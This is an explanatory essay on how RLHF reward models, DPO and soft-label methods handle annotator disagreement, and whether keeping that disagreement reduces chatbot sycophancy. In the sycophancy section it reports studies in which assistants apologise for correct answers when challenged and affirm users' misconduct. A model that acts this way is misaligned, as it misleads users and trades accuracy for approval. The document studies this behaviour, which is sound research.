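# Reward Models That Keep Annotator Disagreement, and Whether They Reduce Sycophancy

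## How human comparisons become a reward, and what sycophancy means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a language model, which by itself only continues a text, into a chatbot that answers people usefully. Developers show people two replies to the same request, ask which is better, and use many thousands of these judgements to adjust the model. These annotators often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found diverging judgements in over 30% of the examples in two datasets. Most training methods reduce the judgements on each example to a single verdict. Some newer methods keep the disagreement, which raises the question of whether they would also reduce sycophancy, a well-known tendency of chatbots trained this way to agree with whoever is talking to them.

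### From a comparison to a score

MultiPref, one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, holds about 10,000 preference pairs. Each pair consists of two replies to the same prompt, with a record of which one was preferred. Four annotators judged each pair. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply works through a numbered list of considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Suppose three annotators prefer the short reply and one prefers the long one. The common practice is to take a majority vote, so the training data would contain a single label marking the short reply as preferred.

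The next step is to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a number, the reward. Nobody tells it what the right number is. Training has only the comparisons to go on, and the link between comparisons and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring reply *a* to reply *b* depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

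Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward is meaningful only relative to another reward for the same prompt.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For a pair in which *a* won, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

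$$L = -\log \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

Say the reward model gives the short necklace reply 1.2 and the long one 0.2. The difference is 1, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the short reply is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the two rewards were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push hard to reverse them. But the loss also falls as the gap widens. At a difference of 3, the predicted chance is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. The majority-vote label therefore keeps pushing the two scores further apart, even though one annotator in four chose the long reply. The label itself sets no limit on the gap, though other pairs and limits on training do.

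The reward model also receives no information about who made each judgement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affected the annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example. Another is the instruction the annotator was following, since developers sometimes pool comparisons made for helpfulness with those made for harmlessness.

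### From a score to a chatbot

The chatbot itself enters the process as a policy, a probability distribution over possible replies to a prompt. In the reinforcement learning stage the policy generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Left to itself this would drift towards whatever odd text happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as maximising

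$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the reply, π the policy, and KL a standard measure of how far its probabilities have moved from those of the base model. The number β sets the pressure: the larger it is, the more the reward counts and the less the penalty does. The ideal solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

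Training multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the base model gave only the two necklace replies, with equal probability, a reward gap of 1 would make the short reply about 2.7 times as likely as the long one at β = 1, and about 20 times as likely at β = 3. At β = 3, users would therefore see the short reply about 95% of the time, although only three of the four people preferred it.

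Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, gets to a similar place without training a separate reward model. It relies on solving the last equation for the reward. Up to a term that is the same for every reply to a prompt, a reply's reward equals the logarithm of how much more likely the trained policy is to produce it than the base model was, divided by β. The shared term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, which leaves an expression that fits straight into the Bradley–Terry formula:

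$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Developers can then train the policy on preference pairs with the same loss as before. With β = 1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the short reply and halved that of the long one implies that 80% of annotators would choose the short one. The reward is now implicit in the policy's probabilities, and a majority-vote label affects it in the same way.

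### Why annotators disagree

A three-to-one split among annotators can come from an error, an ambiguous task, or a difference in tastes or values. These causes call for different responses, but the label is the same whichever one produced the split.

Annotators make errors when they slip, get tired or miss mistakes in the replies. In one pair that Zhang and colleagues examined, the user wanted an algorithm for a problem in number theory, and a reply offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing primes. An annotator who does not know the subject could easily miss the mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats such disagreement as noise to be removed by fixing the mistakes or clarifying the guidelines.

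Ambiguity leads annotators to answer different questions. For example, a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One reply described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other printed a command prompt and waited. Both are fair readings of the request. The instructions to annotators can be ambiguous too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. In that case, they recommend fixing the question before modeling the annotators who answered it.

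When annotators understand the task and make no mistakes but still disagree, their tastes or values differ. The necklace pair is a matter of taste. Values matter when a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one reply lists some while the other says that physical discipline is not acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues labelled the causes of disagreement by hand in samples from MultiPref and from HelpSteer2, a second dataset with three to five annotators per pair. In MultiPref, length contributed to 38% of the disagreements, an underspecified prompt to 20%, and errors to 14%. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 44%, 22% and 24%. These figures are rough, because the samples were small and a disagreement could have several causes, but they are evidence against treating every dissenting vote as a mistake.

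A dissenting vote may not express a settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without having an opinion, just because someone had asked. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Any method that keeps disagreement will therefore keep careless answers along with considered ones unless something else filters them out.

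### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or validating a user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for correcting or challenging them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants they tested often apologised for correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

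*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts agreeableness as sycophancy only when a model affirms the user in place of using independent judgement or making a correction that was due. Politeness, warmth and honest agreement are acceptable. A reply can also be sycophantic without containing a factual error, which matters because much of what people ask chatbots has no checkable answer.

Social sycophancy is excessive affirmation of a user's actions or self-image. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, took cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. The human answer was that he was in the wrong, because visitors should take their rubbish home when there are no bins. GPT-4o said he was not at fault and called his intention to clean up "commendable". In a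 later, larger study of 11 models, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also noted that a chatbot can affirm users while disagreeing with what they say. For example, a chatbot that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" is both contradicting the user and flattering him.

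### Two quantities to keep apart

Sycophancy is fairly easy to measure when a user's belief is plainly false. Shapira and colleagues take prompts that convey a false belief and compute how often the policy endorses it. This method doesn't work for contested political and moral questions. If a chatbot tells a supporter of a higher minimum wage that the minimum wage should go up, it may be flattering the user, or it may give everyone the same answer.

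The way to find out is to put the question three times: by a user who expresses no view, by a supporter and by an opponent. The answers given to the neutral user, over many repetitions, form the model's stated-opinion distribution. The user-conditioned shift is the difference between the other two results:

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{model supports} \mid \text{user supports}) - P(\text{model supports} \mid \text{user opposes})$$

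The table gives invented figures for one chatbot and for two ways retraining might change it. Each percentage is the share of replies that favour raising the minimum wage.

| | User expresses no view | User supports | User opposes | User-conditioned shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 70% | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Retraining A | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| Retraining B | 70% | 73% | 67% | 6 points |

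After retraining A, the chatbot looks balanced when asked neutral questions, so anyone who tested it only with those would report a success. But it still shifts its answers towards its users' views exactly as much as before. Retraining B removed most of that shift without changing the chatbot's stated opinions.

A test for sycophancy has to present both sides of a question, because a model may favor one side whatever the user says. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with prompts that stated opposite opinions. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it rejected the reverse claim about as often, so the agreement was not flattery. On cats and dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took.

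A question that doesn't state the asker's identity is a less neutral baseline than it seems. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 partisan survey questions to six models from 2024 and 2025. With no stated identity, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of items. That figure fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked which answer the unidentified asker wanted, the models gave the Democratic one 75% of the time. Such self-reports are weak evidence of what happens inside a model, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge. Still, the result is a good reason to measure the shift directly between answers to a supporter and answers to an opponent, since the shift from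 the neutral answer to one side alone could look very small or very large depending on the side chosen.

Their askers stated a political identity but no opinion on the question, which is a different cue. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, varied the two separately across 13 models and found that a model's susceptibility to one did not necessarily predict its susceptibility to the other. The user-conditioned shift defined above concerns professed opinions. A shift is not always a fault, because a user's message may contain a reason worth weighing. But if an opinion stated without reasons moves the answer by 50 points, it is hard to attribute the shift to reasons.

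### The question and the four methods

The central question is whether reward models that keep annotator disagreement reduce the user-conditioned shift and social sycophancy, or mainly change the stated-opinion distribution. The answer is not obvious, because annotators who disagree about the minimum wage may still all prefer replies that agree with the user.

Four methods keep the disagreement:

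- Soft labels replace the majority verdict with the share of annotators who preferred each reply, which for the necklace pair is 0.75 and 0.25.
- Annotator-specific heads are small output layers on a shared network, each of which predicts the judgements of one annotator.
- A jury is a chosen set of modelled annotators whose predicted judgements a developer combines into a verdict.
- A distributional reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single number.

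## What is lost when annotators' labels are averaged

Developers can combine several judgements in two easily confused ways, by taking a majority vote before training or by pooling the judgements during training. A majority vote turns the four judgements on the necklace pair into one label, so the reward model never receives the dissenting vote. With pooling, the developer keeps all four as separate examples, three for the short reply and one for the long one, and fits a single reward to the whole collection.

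On one pair taken alone, pooling loses less. If *d* is the short reply's reward minus the long reply's, the average loss over the four judgements is

$$L = -0.75 \log \sigma(d) - 0.25 \log \sigma(-d)$$

The loss is smallest when σ(*d*) = 0.75, which corresponds to a gap *d* of about 1.1. The dissenting vote stops the gap from growing further, and training on soft labels relies on the same effect. But pooling still leaves one number per reply, and the reward model has no information about who judged what. With many annotators and many replies, it is less clear what that number measures.

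### Pooled training counts wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a reply is the average share of annotators who prefer it to each of the candidate replies:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{c \in A} p(a,c)$$

Here *A* is the set of candidate replies and *p(a,c)* is the share of annotators who prefer *a* to *c*. A reply's comparison with itself counts as one half. A reply that nearly everyone prefers to every alternative scores close to 1.

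The proof is short. When reply *a* beats reply *c* in a comparison, training pushes the reward of *a* up, and it pushes harder if the model expected *a* to lose. When *a* loses, training pushes its reward down. The pushes balance when

$$\sum_{c} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c} p(a,c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for *a* against the field, and the right side is the number it gets. Every reply faces the same field, and predicted wins rise with reward, so a reply with more actual wins must have a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the order stays the same when developers add a penalty on large rewards. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version of the proof without the penalty.

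Voting and pooling can rank the same replies differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a counterexample with three replies, using utility to measure how much a reply benefits each annotator. Reply A has a utility of 10 for 60% of annotators and 0 for the rest. Reply B has a utility of 3 for 90% of annotators and 1 for the rest, and reply C has a utility of 2 for everyone. If annotators always choose the reply with the higher utility for them, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. Solving the balance equations for those shares gives the rewards in the last column.

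| Reply | Average utility | Borda count | Fitted reward (C set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

A majority vote on each pair would put A first, and A also has the highest average utility. Pooling the labels puts B first because B beats C so heavily. The fitted model predicts that 54% of annotators prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda, which favours consensus options and can fail to choose an option that would win every head-to-head vote.

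The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any pair of replies, and a reward model that can give any reply any number. But real datasets often have just two replies to a prompt, and then the Borda order is simply the majority order. Anything the reward model learns beyond that order depends on how it generalises from other prompts. Limits on the reward can make matters worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues showing that when rewards must be a weighted sum of a reply's features, Bradley–Terry training can rank one reply below another even though every annotator prefers the first.

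### When the ranking matches average utility

Averaging does not harm the ranking in one important case. Suppose each annotator's utility for a reply is the average utility plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under a mild further condition, the Borda order then matches the average-utility order. Lapses of attention that affect all replies equally would fit this description.

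The two orders can part when opinions about some replies vary much more than opinions about others. Their example is a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college, and which trains it on customers' feedback. Some replies mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather read something else. As an illustration, say that 80% of annotators lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the grant information and 20% gain 10. The average utility of showing it is

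$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = +1.2$$

so showing it is better on average. But only 20% of the judgements favour showing it, and the learned reward for hiding it comes out higher by about 1.4. If the base model was equally likely to do either, training at β = 3 would leave a chatbot that mentions the grant about 1.5% of the time. A majority vote gets this case wrong too, with no dissenting labels to limit the gap.

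The labels would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 instead of 10, because a comparison records which reply someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces each utility with its percentile among that person's utilities for all the replies, and then averages the percentiles. Large gains and losses therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities. They add that this is sometimes desirable, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

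No training method can recover average utility from comparisons alone. Suppose annotators compare two replies, and the first is worth 0 to all of them. The second might be worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the rest, an average of +1, or it might be worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Annotators split evenly in both cases. Knowing who cast each vote wouldn't help, because the same people vote the same way in both. This limit applies to any method that keeps disagreement but collects only comparisons. Developers who want to know how strongly people feel have to ask them, for instance by collecting ratings. In theory, fitting a model to true utilities by least squares recovers the average, but people may use a rating scale in different ways.

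The college example also assumes that people always choose what is best for them. If their choices are partly random but more reliable when more is at stake, the vote shares carry some information about how strong their preferences are. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this to limit how bad the Borda winner can be. The best achievable average utility is at most a certain multiple of the Borda winner's, and the multiple depends on how sharply choices follow utilities. By the paper's formula, it is about 1.2 when the sharpness parameter is 1 and about 25 when it is 10, so the loss could be slight or severe.

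### Why annotators might misreport

Another well-known weakness of Borda is that voters can gain by lying. Suppose three of five annotators rank the replies A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C. Honest answers give A a Borda count of 0.70 and B 0.63, so A comes first. If the two now claim to prefer C to A, A drops to 0.57 and B wins. Under a majority vote on each pair, this lie would not have changed the winner, because A would still beat C by three votes to two.

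Siththaranjan and colleagues present a theoretical risk that annotators will misreport their preferences to influence the model. Paid annotators who never use the finished chatbot have little reason to do this. Customers whose ratings train a product they rely on have more reason to, and a system that learns from pooled ratings has no record of who gave each one.

### What annotators disagree about

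How much these results matter in practice depends on how often annotators disagree and what they disagree about. Zhang and colleagues could study this only because the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 teams helped them release the individual judgements, which had previously been available only in aggregated form.

In the MultiPref dataset, 189 annotators chose the better reply or called a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, about 1,000 US-based crowdworkers scored the replies in roughly 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one had a significant preference. By that definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

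They sorted samples of these pairs into ten categories, including length, underspecified prompts and errors. One pair could fall into several categories.

| Class | Category | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Which of two valid readings of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
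| Style | Format | Whether to use lists or headings, and how | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which bean recipe in the manner of "Jabberwocky" is better | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How technical an account of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or call it impossible | 4% | 4% |
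| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which of two ways of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Errors | How much a mistake matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

Classifying the causes of annotator disagreement by hand takes judgement. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement was a little under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, differing tastes and unclear requests account for more of the annotators' disagreement than errors do.

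But most of these tastes have little to do with moral or political values. In both datasets, the most common style disputes are about length and format. Disputes about safety and refusals are common in MultiPref but almost absent from HelpSteer2, so whether there is any disagreement over values to keep depends largely on the dataset. None of the ten categories is about whether a reply agrees with the user. Annotators may rarely disagree about that, or their disagreements may be counted under other categories, and the taxonomy doesn't show which.

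### Standard reward models take a side anyway

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether ordinary reward models detect when annotators are split. They trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once with majority-vote labels (voting) and once with every annotator's label as a separate example (pooling). They then computed the probability each model gave to the reply it favoured, using about 500 pairs it had not trained on. If a model detects a split, this probability should be closer to 50%.

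| Test pairs | MultiPref, voting | MultiPref, pooling | HelpSteer2, voting | HelpSteer2, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Annotators diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Each reply had significant support | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the models were as decisive about divided pairs as about agreed ones, and slightly more decisive when annotators on both sides had strong preferences. Pooling lowered the MultiPref model's confidence by about 12 points on average, but the drop was almost the same for divided and agreed pairs. On HelpSteer2, the models were only 3 or 4 points less confident about divided pairs. Models trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores directly also scored the two responses far apart when each had significant support from annotators.

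This is consistent with the necklace calculation, in which pooling set the gap to match the split, because that calculation describes a pair the model has already fitted. On a new pair, the model has to infer the likely split from the text, and a single gap has to represent both how much better one reply is and how many people think so. A gap of 1 could mean that everyone has a mild preference, or that three-quarters of annotators have a strong one.

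Zhang and colleagues also used the gap as a detector, treating a small one as a sign that annotators had diverged. They measured how often the detector ranked a random diverging pair as more divided than a random other pair, so guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whichever labels they had trained on. Two much larger, publicly released reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. The paper's own models, which give each response a range of scores, did better.

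This audit is from 2024, its own models were small, and some rows of the table are based on fewer than 100 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also did not train a chatbot on the reward models. Their inference that such rewards would teach a chatbot to serve one group's preferences follows from the mathematics, but they did not observe it.

### More than one acceptable reply

Even when annotators agree on which reply is better, their comparison doesn't show whether the losing reply was also acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied this in Malaysia, where one question can have several defensible answers. They give the example of the country's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

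Twenty participants judged replies to 107 prompts, which the researchers had based on topics from Malaysian online discussion. Language models wrote three replies to each prompt, and three participants marked each reply as acceptable or not, with a short reason, rather than picking a winner. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were acceptable to two or more of the three participants. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a reply with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Choosing a single winner would discard the second reply.

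The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they rated (about 65%). If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The researchers checked for indiscriminate approval and found that participants who accepted more replies were no less likely to side with the majority, but with 20 participants that check is weak. The study does show that people often accept several replies when they are free to do so.

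Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model or a chatbot. Their analysis keeps only the top reply, which discards more than a reward model would. Two replies with nearly equal rewards remain nearly equally likely after mild training, and the runner-up disappears only when β is large. Even so, if annotators must choose one reply, the data will contain a winner whether or not they saw much difference, and no later step can recover which replies they would have accepted.

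### The objection that disagreement is noise

Many of these splits may not be worth keeping, since they come from errors or concern only length, layout or an unclear request. Some researchers treat disagreement mainly as something to remove. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of noisy labels in public preference datasets at anywhere from small discrepancies to nearly 50%. It warns that reward models memorise the bad labels and fail to learn the pattern behind the good ones. But calling a label noise assumes that the pair has a right answer. The same paper accepts that preference judgements are subjective and that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so some of what it counts as noise could be differences of opinion.

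Ghafouri and colleagues draw a finer distinction among answers with no opinion behind them, preferences that people form on the spot, and stable preferences, which stay the same when a question is reworded or asked again. Someone who picks reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. They also accept that people's preferences are probably stable when one reply is clearly better than the other. The problem of unstable preferences is worst for questions about values, the questions that most interest people who want to preserve disagreement.

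Averaging works well when annotators' mistakes are random and independent. If three annotators each make independent mistakes 20% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. Pooling their labels also works, because random errors that affect all replies equally don't change the ranking. If disagreement were only evenly spread noise, averaging would lose very little.

The evidence suggests that annotator disagreement is partly systematic. Zhang and colleagues found disagreement tied to particular features of replies, such as length and refusals. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency skewed ratings in particular directions, so removing the least consistent people moved average harm ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Majority voting doesn't correct a mistake that most annotators share, and it discards considered dissent along with careless dissent.

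A better response is to separate errors from disagreement before training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discards logically inconsistent labels but keeps differences of degree. For example, if annotators agree on which reply is better, but one grades the worse reply "normal" and another grades it "bad", the method keeps both grades. It doesn't help with harder cases like the Pell Grant example, where annotators disagree about which reply is better.

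For the harder cases, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking the same person the same question again, changing its wording, or changing the order of the replies. Answers that keep changing deserve less weight, and stable ones are the best candidates for methods that preserve disagreement. These checks need a record of who gave which answer, which a majority-vote label does not include. Noise is therefore a reason to filter individual judgements, which requires keeping them.

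## Training on the split itself with soft labels

Once a dataset includes the individual judgements, the simplest way to use them is to train on the split, with soft labels such as 0.75 and 0.25 for the necklace pair. The developer needs only the vote counts, not the annotators' identities.

### The loss and where it stops

Let *p* be the share of annotators who prefer reply *a* to reply *b*, and let *d* be the reward of *a* minus the reward of *b*. The soft-label loss is

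$$L_{\text{soft}}(d) = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for a pair that *a* won.

Pooling every annotator's judgement as a separate example comes to the same thing. Suppose *n* annotators judge a pair and *k* of them prefer *a*. Their separate losses add up to

$$-k\log\sigma(d) - (n-k)\log\sigma(-d) = n\left[-\tfrac{k}{n}\log\sigma(d) - \left(1-\tfrac{k}{n}\right)\log\sigma(-d)\right]$$

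The expression in brackets is the soft-label loss with *p* = *k*/*n*. If every pair has the same number of annotators, as in MultiPref, the factor *n* is constant and doesn't affect which rewards fit best. If the number varies, as in HelpSteer2, pooling gives a pair with five judgements more weight than a pair with three. A developer can restore the equivalence by multiplying each pair's soft-label loss by its number of annotators.

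Findings about pooled training therefore carry over to soft labels, apart from any difference in how the two handle ties. This means experiments that compare training on all ratings with training on majority votes are also evidence about soft labels. The pooled reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained barely reflected annotator disagreement on new pairs, which is a reason to expect less from soft labels.

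Gradient descent on the soft-label loss pushes on the gap *d* with strength *p* − σ(*d*), which falls to zero when the predicted share, σ(*d*), equals the actual share, *p*. For the necklace pair, this happens at a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, where pooling also stops. Beyond this point, training pulls the two rewards back together, whereas a majority-vote label sets *p* to 1 and keeps pushing them apart. If the base model was equally likely to give either reply, a gap of ln 3 at β = 1 makes the chatbot choose the short one 75% of the time, matching the annotators. Stronger optimization makes the chatbot choose the short reply more often than the annotators did.

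On a single pair, soft labels shrink the reward gap between the two replies without reversing it. If three of four annotators prefer the reply that agrees with the user, that reply still gets the higher reward.

### Two camps or one undecided crowd

A 60/40 split can mean that 60% of annotators would always pick reply *a* and 40% would always pick *b*, or that every annotator is undecided and would pick *a* 60% of the time. In both cases, the expected soft label is 0.6 and the best reward gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

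Recruiting more annotators gives a more precise estimate of the 60% but doesn't distinguish the two cases. If each person answers once, the number of votes for *a* follows the same probability distribution in both.

Asking the same people again does help. Let *q* be one annotator's own probability of picking *a*. The soft label estimates the average of *q* across annotators, which is *p*, and contains no information about how much *q* varies between them. But the chance that a randomly chosen annotator gives the same answer on two independent occasions is

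$$1 - 2p(1-p) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

In the undecided crowd, *q* is 0.6 for everyone, so its variance is zero and people repeat their answer 52% of the time. With two firm camps, the variance is 0.24 and people repeat their answer 100% of the time. A result of 76% would be halfway between the two. People may remember their first answer, which would make them look firmer than they are, so the second question should be asked later or worded differently.

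Researchers can also use annotator identities to tell whether annotators are split into camps or all undecided, provided that the same people judge several pairs that raise the same issue. A person's vote on one pair predicts their vote on the next only if there are camps.

A 60/40 soft label favoring reply *a* over reply *b* can come from annotators who are all undecided or from a crowd in which 40% consistently prefer *b*. Training on the label treats these cases identically, but the difference affects what a developer should do. Undecided people would probably be content with either reply, whereas a chatbot that always gives *a* to the divided crowd would disappoint the same 40% every time. If *a* agrees with the user and *b* corrects them, that 40% wants correction.

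### Soft labels inside DPO

The same loss works for DPO, using the reward gap that its policy implies. Plain DPO keeps widening that gap, so the policy drifts from the base model and the penalty for drifting becomes less effective.

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in 2023 to address this. It assumes that every label has the same small chance ε of being wrong, and it replaces the target of 1 with 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the gap stops growing at ln 9, or about 2.2. Later researchers replaced this constant target with each pair's own soft label, which gives the soft-label loss above.

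Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, took the target from vote counts. If *v*<sub>a</sub> and *v*<sub>b</sub> are the votes for the two replies, the target is

$$\frac{v_a + c}{v_a + v_b + 2c}$$

This is the expected true share, given the votes and a prior that favours neither reply. The constant *c*, which they set to 1, pulls the target towards 0.5 when there are few votes. Four votes to none gives 0.83, while forty to none gives 0.98. In one of their examples, from a Reddit discussion about cutting the sugar in a cheesecake, one pair of comments has 15 votes against 14 and another has 101 against 9. Standard training treats the two pairs alike, but their method gives them targets of 0.52 and 0.91.

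GPT-4 Turbo then judged the trained models' replies against those of the models before preference training. On general prompts, the replies from LLaMA 7B won 33% of the time after plain DPO, 52% after conservative DPO with a constant ε of 0.3, and 55% with the vote-based targets. Most of that gain came from limiting the gap at all, since a constant ε carries no information about which pairs were controversial. But with the smaller Pythia 2.8B, the constant did worse than plain DPO (50% against 56%), and the vote-based targets reached 57%. Reddit votes also only roughly approximate annotators' comparisons, because a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes plus one, and no voter had to choose between two comments.

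*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses soft labels differently. Its method, GDPO, replaces the probability of the preferred reply with a weighted geometric average of both replies' probabilities, with weights *p* and 1 − *p*. For the other reply, it swaps the weights. After taking logarithms and subtracting, most of the expression cancels and leaves

$$L_{\text{GDPO}}(d) = -\log \sigma\big((2p-1)\,d\big)$$

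An evenly split pair has 2*p* − 1 = 0 and no influence on training, while a unanimous pair has its usual influence. For splits in between, disagreement reduces a pair's influence but doesn't set a gap at which training stops pushing the two rewards apart. The table shows the push on the gap for a 3-to-1 split under each loss. A negative value pulls the two rewards together.

| Current gap | Majority-vote label | Conservative DPO with the soft label | GDPO |
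|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.09 |

Both methods use soft labels, but only conservative DPO trains the model to reproduce the split between annotators. GDPO uses the split to measure how much to trust the majority, and on a single pair, the gap it learns between the two responses can grow without limit.

The paper presents this as an advantage. The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and had it generate replies by always taking the most likely next token. On prompts for step-by-step plans for everyday tasks, its plans beat those of the larger PaLM 2-L 83% of the time after plain DPO, 76% after conservative DPO and 85% after GDPO. Against GPT-4's plans, the figures were 66%, 36% and 72%. Yet conservative DPO was the best of the three, on average, at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. The paper's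 explanation is that a model can match the preference data closely even if its single most likely reply is poor.

That explanation is reasonable for a developer who wants the best single reply. But a test of only the most likely output does not measure whether a model preserves a minority preference, so these win rates are not evidence against conservative DPO as a way to keep disagreement.

PaLM 2-L, rather than human annotators, produced the soft labels in these experiments. The researchers showed it two replies, asked which was preferable, and converted its probabilities for the two answers into a label, averaging over both orders. A label of 0.7 therefore reflects one model's uncertainty and may not mean that 70% of any group of people would prefer that reply. The model's choices agreed with human judgements on 81% of 861 pairs of plans, but this doesn't show that its labels matched the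 size of human splits. PaLM 2-L also judged the final results, so the models were partly trained to match the preferences of the model that evaluated them. The researchers did only one training run for each setting.

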